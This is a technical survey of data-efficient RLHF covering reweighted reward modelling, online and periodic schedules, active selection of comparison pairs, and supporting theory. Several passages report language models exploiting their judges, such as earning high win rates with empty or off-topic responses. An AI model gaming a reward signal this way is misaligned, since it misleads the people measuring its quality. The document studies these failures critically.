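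Two Google DeepMind studies on language models update the reward model as comparisons come in and ask about responses whose quality is still uncertain. Each reports needing about a tenth as many comparisons as its baseline, though both used a program instead of human judges.

### Why a fixed batch loses value

Suppose people like summaries of about 40 words, and the starting model writes summaries of 15 to 35 words. In almost every comparison, people prefer the longer summary, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the language model learns to write 80 words. Collecting more comparisons of short summaries would only strengthen the mistake. A few comparisons between summaries of 40 and 80 words would correct it, but the starting model never wrote summaries that long.

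Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that training the reward model only on the starting model's responses can keep standard RLHF from reaching the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly must make some errors, and training keeps them small on the starting model's responses. Once the language model writes differently, it would be better for the errors to be small on its new responses instead. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. This keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the language model can improve.

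Ackermann and colleagues try to get more out of the old comparisons by giving extra weight to those that resemble what the language model now writes. For responses A and B, the weight is

π(A) π(B) / (π₀(A) π₀(B)),

where π is the current model's probability of writing a response and π₀ the starting model's. If the current model is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times. The program retrains the reward model with these weights, continues training the language model, and repeats. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest language model instead of the original one.

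On a summarization task with a small language model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74% over three runs, with no new labels. Another reward model judged the summaries. However, in a separate single run, changing the KL penalty alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The weights had little effect because they vary so much for long texts that the team had to flatten them by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Reweighting also can't make up for samples that aren't in the data, such as the missing 80-word summaries.

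New comparisons can fill such gaps. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound with a term for the mismatch between the judged responses and those the trained model produces. Collecting comparisons of responses more like the trained model's own can shrink this term, although the theory doesn't specify how many to collect.

A fixed batch can still be the better choice if it comes from a much stronger model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base, a language model with little previous fine-tuning, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Mistral-Base improved more from pairs written by the far larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own pairs. Two models already tuned to follow instructions did better with their own responses. When the learner is still weak, the quality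 of the examples seems to matter more than how closely they match its own responses.

### Three schedules

Developers can combine collecting comparisons and training in three ways:

- **Offline RLHF.** People compare responses from the starting model. The reward model trains on all the answers, and then the language model trains against this fixed reward model.
- **Periodic RLHF.** The same process runs in rounds. After each round, the improved language model writes the responses for the next set of comparisons, and the reward model trains again.
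- **Online RLHF.** Both models change after every small batch of answers. With 64 comparisons per batch, 200,000 comparisons allow 3,125 updates.

Most of the robot experiments already collected feedback periodically, with PEBBLE and its successors using a new batch of answers every few thousand steps. Commercial language models are now trained in a similar way. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes modern training as many rounds of generating new responses and scoring them with a reward model or an AI judge. Weekly deliveries of human comparisons, like those in the contracts Lambert described earlier, also fit a periodic schedule.

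An online schedule needs judges to respond quickly, because the next questions depend on the last answers. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. That takes 26 hours if 64 people work at the same time and each batch takes five minutes, but more than ten months if each batch takes a day to come back.

Interest in updating the reward model and the language model together has grown. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists several recent methods that do this, because a fixed reward model makes it easier for the language model to earn high scores with poor responses. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) reports that online versions of DPO-style training have overtaken offline ones. Its method cuts the computation needed by a factor of three, which is separate from any reduction in human answers.

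### Exploring with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and the program chose two of them for comparison. The team retrained the reward model after every 32 comparisons. To measure progress, they had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to a new prompt and counted how often a simulated judge preferred that response to a single ordinary one.

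The usual practice is to compare two random responses, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration. Choosing pairs more carefully requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which they got from an epistemic neural network. Such a network takes an index z as input along with the prompt and response, and each value of z gives one reward function that fits the comparisons so far. In this study, z selected one member of an ensemble of ten small networks, all of which used Gemini Nano's internal representation of the text.

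The ensemble predicts better than a single network when one answer helps to predict another. Suppose people either always prefer a certain style of joke or never do, but nobody knows which. A single network predicts a 50% chance that the joke wins each of two comparisons and, because it treats them as independent, a 25% chance that it wins both. If half the ensemble's members predict that the joke will always win and half that it never will, the ensemble also predicts 50% for each comparison, but it correctly predicts a 50% chance of winning both. In the 2024 tests, the single network and the ensemble were about equally good at predicting individual answers, but the ensemble was much better at predicting pairs.

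The most successful way to use this uncertainty was double Thompson sampling:

1. Pick an ensemble member at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick another member at random and take its favourite.
3. If both picked the same response, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, take a random second response.

Both responses then have some chance of being the best. A rule that selects the most uncertain comparison can choose a quite different pair. The next table shows two ensemble members' scores for four responses.

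| Response | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.0 | −4.0 |

For C against D, the members predict that C wins with probability 0.02 and 0.98, a variance of 0.23. For A against B, they predict 0.62 and 0.38, a variance of 0.015. A program that maximises variance, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, therefore selects C and D for comparison. But both members rate A and B above C and D, so the result won't change which response the program picks. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B whenever it draws both members.

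The results, averaged over five runs, fit this reasoning. Infomax did very well at first, when almost any information was useful, but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level of performance that double Thompson sampling reached with about 3,000. Both methods updated the reward model equally often, so the saving came from the choice of responses. Another method, which favoured responses with high predicted reward but ignored uncertainty, also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

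The judge in these tests was a larger reward model trained on human comparisons. It drew each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made it less predictable than most scripted teachers. When given the same comparison twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, the rate expected for a pair in which it prefers one response 74.5% of the time. The tests therefore didn't depend on an error-free judge.

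Keeping the language model fixed simplified the experiment but limited the quality of the answers. The team could use the reward model to pick a good response from the 100, but not to train the language model to write a better one. Every method's performance levelled off within the experiment, which the team attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

### Training both models at once

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026) trained the language model as well. It started from a version of Gemma with about nine billion parameters and used about 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each batch, the program goes through these steps:

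1. Write. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. Predict. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts, for every pair, the probability that the judge will prefer the first response.
3. Ask. The program sends the judge the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, one pair per prompt.
4. Update the reward model. The main reward model and all 100 ensemble members train on the 64 answers.
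5. Update the language model. The main reward model compares responses to the prompts, and the language model becomes more likely to write those that compare well.

In one example of the selection in step 3, the prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so the judge's choice between them would be informative.

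This is the same infomax rule that underperformed in 2024. It probably works better here because the responses come from the current language model. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad responses like C and D, so the uncertain pairs are more likely to matter. Hu and colleagues got a similar benefit by choosing comparisons from a robot's recent behaviour.

The ensemble also differs from earlier ones. Each member combines two small networks on top of the shared language model. One, the prior network, has random weights that never change. The other, the differential network, learns from the judge's answers. Suppose the prior networks of two members add 0.8 and −0.5 to a response's score. The differential networks learn to cancel this difference if the judge has compared many similar responses. If the judge has seen nothing similar, much of the difference can remain, and the members disagree.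 This guards against the near-identical members that Driss and colleagues found. Together, the extra networks add well under 5% to the model's size.

### The affirmative nudge

Online RLHF tends to collapse, meaning the language model improves for a while and then suddenly gets worse. The 2026 team prevented this by adding a small positive constant, called the affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal.

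A reinforcement signal determines how strongly an update makes a response more likely, or less likely if the signal is negative. The simplest signal for a comparison is the predicted chance of winning minus one half. Let p be the predicted chance that A beats B, and ε the nudge. Then

signal for A = p − ½ + ε,
signal for B = (1 − p) − ½ + ε,
sum = 2ε.

Without the nudge, the two signals sum to zero, so any push towards one response is matched by an equal push away from the other. If p is 0.7, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.25 and −0.15, giving the pair a net push of 0.1.

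Suppose a model chooses among ten equally likely responses and has a separate adjustable score for each. Without the nudge, an update makes response A more likely and response B less likely, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The nudge makes those eight slightly less likely, so it favours text the model has produced over text it hasn't. In a real language model, responses share words and weights, so lowering B's probability can also lower A's and make untested text more likely. The nudge counteracts this, which may be why it prevents the collapse.

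If the model draws its responses at random, the effects of a constant nudge cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. The nudge affects training only because each batch contains a limited number of responses. A large nudge would therefore add a lot of noise, since the model would reinforce whatever it happened to write, good or bad.

### What updating and exploring each contribute

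With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the 2026 algorithm matched the win rate against the starting model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from The Weekly Salt, points out that the two other methods tested, periodic RLHF and online RLHF without exploration, both did better than offline RLHF but did not match the full algorithm. Updating more often therefore explains part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons, and the changes made for exploration explain the rest.

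Besides the choice of pairs, those changes include a larger network for computing rewards. In the other three algorithms, a single linear layer turned the language model's internal representation into a reward. The exploring version replaced that layer with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and this network also supplied the rewards that trained the language model. Some of the improvement may come from the better reward model. Running the same larger network with randomly chosen pairs would separate the two effects.

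*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compares several online methods on smaller models. All of them collect new answers throughout training, so the timing of collection doesn't explain the differences in their results. The baseline is online DPO, which compares random responses from the current language model. COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses. SEA and AERO choose pairs using an ensemble of reward models, and also train the language model on pseudo-labels for some prompts. The table gives each method's win rate, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a separate AI judge. The number of answers each method used is in brackets.

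| Language model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

SEA and AERO did better than online DPO on every model and used fewer answers. On the 8B model, AERO reached 40.6% after 6,600 answers, about what online DPO reached after 38,400. This nearly sixfold reduction is in addition to the saving from updating online, although it comes from a single run. COPO gave a clear improvement only on the smallest model, so encouraging unfamiliar responses isn't enough by itself.

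Pseudo-labels account for some of the saving. In AERO, each reward model in an ensemble picks the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the picks are split, AERO sends the prompt to the judge. If they mostly agree, the reward models supply the label. These pseudo-labels train only the language model, not the reward models, which avoids the self-reinforcing errors that SURF risks. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random, AERO did worse on average at every budget they compared, so selecting prompts by uncertainty helped beyond the benefit of the extra labels.

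Other methods build exploration into the training objective. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several that derive their exploration bonuses from regret bounds, which are upper limits on how much performance an algorithm loses while it learns.

### The projected thousandfold gain

The 2026 team expects the saving to grow with the number of comparisons. It projects that the algorithm with one million comparisons would match offline RLHF with one billion. To get this figure, the team fitted the same type of curve to the win rates of both methods:

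w(n) = 1 − ½ (n / a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. At n = a, the trained model wins half the time, so it is no better than the starting model. As n grows, the win rate approaches 100%, and it does so faster when b is larger.

The curves imply how the saving grows. Let m be the number of comparisons offline RLHF needs to match the exploring algorithm's win rate with n. Setting the two win rates equal gives

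(m / a_off)^(−b_off) = (n / a_exp)^(−b_exp),

and solving for m gives

m = a_off (n / a_exp)^(b_exp / b_off).

The gain in efficiency is m / n, which is a constant times

n^(b_exp / b_off − 1).

The gain therefore grows as a power of the number of comparisons, n, whenever the exploring algorithm has the larger b. As n increases 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, the reported gain increases about 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. This gives a rough exponent of ln 100 / ln 50 = 1.18, so b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for offline RLHF. If offline RLHF needed 32 times as many comparisons to halve its remaining losses, the exploring algorithm would need only about five times as many.

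The thousandfold gain is extrapolated from these curves to one billion comparisons, 5,000 times the 200,000 that the team used to train offline RLHF. It is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. The next table shows the gains that different ratios between the two values of b would imply, starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons.

| Ratio of b, exploring to offline | Gain at one million comparisons |
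|---|---|
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 1.98 | 460 |
| 1.50 | 71 |
| 1.00 | 10 |

Reducing the ratio by about a tenth cuts the projected gain by more than half. The first few hundred thousand comparisons may not determine b that precisely, because different curves can look alike over the range of the data and diverge beyond it.

The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving until they win every comparison, but in the 2024 experiments all the curves levelled off much earlier. The projection could therefore be too high or too low. The gain stops growing if the exploring algorithm levels off. But if offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate, no number of comparisons would let it catch up, and the gain has no finite value.

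People will probably never test the billion-comparison figure directly. At one minute per comparison, one person would need about 1,900 years without a break. Running the exploring algorithm with one million comparisons is feasible, and would at least show whether its own curve continues as predicted.

### A judge that also marks the exam

In the 2026 experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences chose between responses in place of human raters. The same model was used to calculate the win rates. If it scores bulleted lists higher than people would, an algorithm that learns efficiently will start producing lists after fewer comparisons, and its win rate will rise as if its responses had improved. All the algorithms in the study used the same reward model, so none had special access to it, but the most efficient one may also be the quickest to learn the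 model's errors.

AERO's results on the smallest Llama model depended on the judge. The reward model that had supplied its labels scored it above SEA and COPO for most of training. With AlpacaEval's separate judge, the final scores were so close that Singhal and colleagues did not name a winner, though AERO had reached its score with far fewer labels.

Human judges would also make the task harder because, unlike a reward model, they get tired, disagree with one another and take time to read long responses. The pairs with the highest variance may take longer to judge than random ones, in which case a tenth of the comparisons would need more than a tenth of the time. Singhal and colleagues, whose judge was also a reward model, leave tests with noisy or human answers to future work. Repeating the 2026 experiment with people would also require algorithm details that Google DeepMind has not published.

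## When choosing pairs beats random pairs for language models

Google DeepMind's exploring algorithm and AERO both saved comparisons by selecting responses whose quality was uncertain. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose pairs and trained equal or better language models with as little as one-sixth of the comparisons. But in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain over random pairs, and their selection method made each training cycle 20 times slower.

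Both studies trained language models with DPO and favoured pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. They differed in who wrote the responses and in how the program predicted their quality.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

DPO computes its reward from the language model's own probabilities. If π is the model in training and π₀ the model it started from, the implicit reward of response y to prompt x is

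r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to predict the judge's choices. As with a reward model, each answer changes the model in proportion to w, the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. If the model had the right response ahead by 3, w is 0.05. If it had the wrong one ahead by 3, w is 0.95.

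*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly. In each round, the current model generates two responses to each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts. The program sends the judge the 128 pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, then retrains the original model on all the judge's choices so far. Another version first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses are least predictable.

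The next table shows win rates averaged over nine runs. GPT-4 judged the trained models' film reviews against the starting model's, and their summaries against human-written ones.

| Task | Comparisons | Random | Large difference | Entropy, then large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
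| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, 512 chosen pairs did about as well as 768 random ones, which is a third fewer. On summaries, 384 chosen pairs did slightly better than 512 random ones, though the standard errors are about one percentage point. For the first 128 pairs, choosing was no better than picking at random on either task. At that stage π equals π₀, so every implicit reward is zero and the program has no basis for ranking pairs.

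The weight w can't fully explain these gains. A tied pair has a weight of 0.5 whichever response wins. A pair with a difference of 3 has a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about it more than half the time, which becomes less likely as the model improves. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach on newer models in *ActiveDPO*. The approach did well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it started well and ended up worse than random selection. They think this is because the model by then already ranked most pairs with a large difference correctly.

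Their own method estimates how an answer would change the model. For each pair, it computes the gradient g of the difference in implicit reward, which is the direction in which training on that pair would move the model's weights. The score is

gᵀ V⁻¹ g,

where V accumulates the directions of the pairs already chosen. Suppose the model has two weights, V starts as the identity matrix, and three pairs have gradients of (1, 0), (0.9, 0.44) and (0, 1). All three score about 1 at first. After the program chooses (1, 0), an identical pair would score 0.5, the similar pair (0.9, 0.44) scores 0.6, and (0, 1) still scores 1. The program therefore picks (0, 1) next. In a real language model, the gradients are far too long to store, so the program computes them for a small set of added weights and compresses each to 8,192 numbers.

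Lin and colleagues chose 50 pairs per round from 3,000 candidates. Their method generally did better than random selection and two earlier methods on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The methods' results tended to differ less on larger models. As in Google DeepMind's experiments, the same reward model supplied the answers and the final scores.

Other methods differ in how they estimate uncertainty or when they choose pairs. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes a version of DPO that estimates uncertainty using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that repeated predictions differ. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before anyone answers, which suits projects that send out all their questions at once. They prove that the expected loss in performance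 depends on how well the pairs cover the directions that matter most to the model's behaviour.

In a simplified case with two directions, suppose errors in one matter four times as much as errors in the other, and each pair informs only one of them. If a share p of the budget goes to the more important direction, the loss is proportional to

4/p + 1/(1 − p).

An even split gives 10. The best split puts two thirds on the important direction and gives 9. Han and colleagues also tested their method on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a dataset of 160,800 pairs. Training on the half that their method selected gave higher win rates than training on an arbitrary half.

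### Choosing pairs with a large gap

Melikidze and colleagues use many language models to write the responses. Their program processes 64 prompts at a time:

1. Write. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each respond to the prompt.
2. Predict. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimates each response's reward and gives a range around the estimate that reflects how much the networks disagree.
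3. Choose. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. Judge. A large language model scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The one with the higher average wins.
5. Update. The ensemble trains on the answers so far.

The finished dataset then trains a separate language model with eight billion parameters.

The study's two new rules are both designed to choose pairs with a large gap in quality. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its range and takes the response with the highest draw, then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's.

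To see how this differs from asking where the model is most uncertain, take four responses with these ranges of predicted reward:

| Response | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| C | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

DeltaUCB compares A with C because the gap could be as large as 6. DRTS usually compares A or B with C. Double Thompson sampling, which looks for the best response, compares A with B. Infomax compares C with D because the probability that C wins could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.62, the widest range of any pair.

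If the true gap between A and C is 5, the judge picks A 99.3% of the time, so the answer gives only about 0.06 bits of information. The pair can still be useful because DPO also learns from the text of the responses. It makes the model more likely to write like A, which may come from a much larger model, and less likely to write like C. The result of comparing A with B is less predictable, but DPO would then push the model away from a response nearly as good as A. The earlier Delta Learning Hypothesis similarly holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good the responses are.

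The next table shows the results with about 60,000 prompts and one pair per prompt. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5. The third column gives the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points, on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, for a reward model trained on the same pairs.

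| Rule | Average scores of winner and loser | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 3.7 and 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 and 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better language models with only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. When the selection was repeated with five random seeds, language models gained an average of 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random pairs. Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general quality. Without it, models gained 8.3 points with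 DRTS and 3.6 with random pairs.

A judge may not be needed when the gap between two responses is large. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It produced the best language model in the table without any comparisons. However, its pairs were poor training data for reward models, and it did worse than random pairs when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar algorithms, IPO and SimPO.

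Random pairs also came much closer to DRTS with these algorithms, but only with the large dataset. With SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, while results varied by about 1.5 points between seeds. The one-sixth figure therefore depends partly on using DPO. It also excludes the preference data that went into the ensemble, which builds on an existing reward model.

### Random pairs from the model itself

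Oh and colleagues tested the entropy version of Muldrew and colleagues' method in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from 10,000-example samples of three datasets, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5.

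Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge. In many of the others, the difference was small compared with the variation between the three runs. With the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on chosen ones.

Selection was also slow. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random pairs. Over 313 cycles of 64 comparisons, or about 20,000 in total, selection would add about 15 hours on one GPU, which costs $60 at $4 an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of an answer. If people charge $5 per comparison, selection would cover its cost by saving 12 answers. If an AI judge costs a tenth of a cent per comparison, all 20,000 answers would cost about $20, so selection could not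 save enough to cover the $60.

Some models with high win rates lost general ability, which Oh and colleagues measured on seven standard benchmarks. With DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random harmlessness pairs won 98% of its comparisons, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with the same judge responded with a remark about an election. In one Gemma run with Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, so a judge focused on safety may prefer it.

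Selection helped most clearly on the harmlessness task, where it kept Gemma-2B from collapsing in this way. With Beaver, the model's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs and was unchanged with chosen ones. With DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with chosen ones. But the standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points for Beaver, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would give. Selection also didn't reliably prevent collapse. On the general instructions, with Skywork as judge, Gemma's accuracy fell by more than 9 points with both random and chosen pairs.

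Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one selection method, no model above seven billion parameters and only two sources of prompts. They leave open whether larger models would benefit more or less from selection. Lin and colleagues had already found that the same selection method did worse than random pairs on Llama-2-7B.

### Why the results differ

The source of the responses probably matters most. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, so a program that looks for large gaps in quality can find them. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 9.0. Oh and colleagues drew all their responses from one model, so the gaps were probably small. But Melikidze and colleagues didn't test random pairs within the smaller groups of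 models, so their results don't show whether choosing pairs still helps when all the responses are good.

The methods also predicted quality differently. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* built on a trained reward model, so it could identify poor responses early on. Oh and colleagues' implicit reward starts at zero and reflects only what the language model has learned from the comparisons so far. Their entropy score adds up over all the words in a response, so it may also favour prompts with long responses over prompts where feedback would help most. Better estimates can make selection worthwhile even when all the responses come from one model, since AERO used an ensemble of reward models and did better than random pairs in that setting.

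Random selection was a stronger baseline for Oh and colleagues than in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used online DPO, where even random pairs reflect the model's latest behaviour and so already provide the benefit of updating the model during data collection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, other models wrote the responses, and a random pair could consist of two that taught the model little.

The studies also measured performance differently. Melikidze and colleagues found the one-sixth figure by testing models after different numbers of comparisons. Oh and colleagues compared final results after the same number of comparisons, so a method that learned faster but ended at the same level would have shown no advantage. Their win rates generally came from the judge that had supplied the training answers, while Melikidze and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Neither study used human judges.

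The choice between pairs with large gaps and uncertain pairs depends on what the comparisons will train. Pairs with large gaps suit DPO, which learns directly from the responses. A reward model also has to tell good responses from slightly better ones, so it needs some pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. Infomax gave the worst language model in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table, but its reward model was at least as good as the one trained on random pairs. Google DeepMind also used infomax to train a reward model, with responses from a single, improving model. When the responses came from 30 models, infomax often picked those from small models whose quality was erratic.

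### Deciding whether to pay for selection

A project can find out whether selection is worthwhile before committing most of its budget:

1. Check the range of quality. Have an AI judge score every candidate response to about 100 prompts. If the best and worst responses to the same prompt score almost the same, selecting for large gaps has little to work with. Adding responses from weaker and stronger models may help more than a better selection rule.
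2. Look for answers that nobody needs to give. Pair responses from a strong and a weak model, and ask people about 100 of these pairs. If people choose the strong model's response in 98 or more, use the remaining pairs without asking and save the human comparisons for closer ones.
3. Run a random control. For example, collect 4,000 answers on random pairs and 2,000 on chosen pairs, using the same prompts, candidate responses and training settings. Train one model on 2,000 of the random pairs, one on all 4,000 and one on the chosen pairs, and repeat each run with at least three seeds. If the model trained on 2,000 chosen pairs matches the one trained on 4,000 random pairs, selection has halved the number of answers. If it only matches the model trained on 2,000 random pairs, selection has saved nothing. All 6,000 answers can go into the final training set.
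4. Test for more than win rate. Use a judge that didn't supply the training answers, run a few benchmarks of general ability, and record the length of responses and the number of empty ones. A selection method can be worth paying for if it prevents collapse, but lowering the learning rate or using a better judge may do the same for less.
5. Compare the costs. Multiply the expected number of answers saved by the price of an answer, then subtract the cost of writing extra responses and choosing among them. Writing the responses can cost far more than choosing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used about 600 GPU-hours to write them and 32 to run the selection loop.
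6. Keep some random pairs. Selection can stop helping as the model improves, as it did on Llama-2-7B. If one pair in ten remains random, the project can periodically train one model on these pairs and another on an equal number of recently chosen ones. When the chosen pairs no longer produce a better model, it can switch to random selection for the rest of the budget.

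## What theory says about how many comparisons are needed

Experiments compare methods on particular tasks, while a proof gives an upper limit on how many comparisons a method needs on any task that meets the proof's assumptions. Most proofs make strong assumptions, requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the answers to follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even so, the theory explains why some comparisons are far more informative than others, and why researchers disagree about whether language models need deliberate exploration.

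### Regret and query complexity

Regret is the total reward an agent misses while it learns, compared with following the best policy throughout. If the best policy earns 10 per episode and the agent earns 6, 8 and 9 in its first three episodes, its regret over those episodes is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Query complexity is the number of comparisons people have to answer. It can be lower than the number of episodes because the agent may act in some episodes without a human comparison.

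Theorists describe how regret, the total loss, grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows as √T, the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving that average takes four times as many rounds. If regret grows as log T, halving the average takes only a little more than twice as many.

### What one comparison adds

Suppose the reward of a clip is a weighted sum of d features, such as a robot's speed and how quiet it is. Write θ for the list of unknown weights and x for the first clip's features minus the second's. The reward gap is θ·x, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into p, the probability that the person picks the first clip. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is p − 1 or p, depending on the answer, and either way it changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the gap changes. This curvature shows how quickly the fit gets worse when the estimated gap is wrong. For the weights,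 the curvature is the matrix p(1 − p) x xᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is p(1 − p) xᵢxⱼ. Adding up all the comparisons gives the information matrix,

M = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

With many answers, the inverse of M gives the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so the predicted reward gap for a pair with feature difference z has a standard error of about √(zᵀM⁻¹z).

D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of M. With two features, the weights that fit the answers well form an ellipse whose area is proportional to 1/√det M, so a larger determinant leaves a smaller range of plausible rewards.

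For example, let "speed pairs" differ only in speed, by (1, 0), and "quietness pairs" only in quietness, by (0, 1). If all the pairs are nearly tied, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Ten comparisons then give these results:

| Speed pairs | Quietness pairs | Determinant of M | Standard error, speed weight | Standard error, quietness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | unlimited |
| 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
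| 5 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The even split is D-optimal, and its ellipse has 40% less area than the ellipse from nine speed pairs and one quietness pair. A program can also build the design one pair at a time, since each new pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), this is the score that Lin and colleagues used to choose pairs for DPO.

### Why lopsided pairs teach little

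When one clip is much better, the person almost always picks it, so p(1 − p) is close to zero. The next table shows pairs that differ only in speed, with a true speed weight of 1. The last column is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in speed.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better clip | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
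| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | 0.021 |

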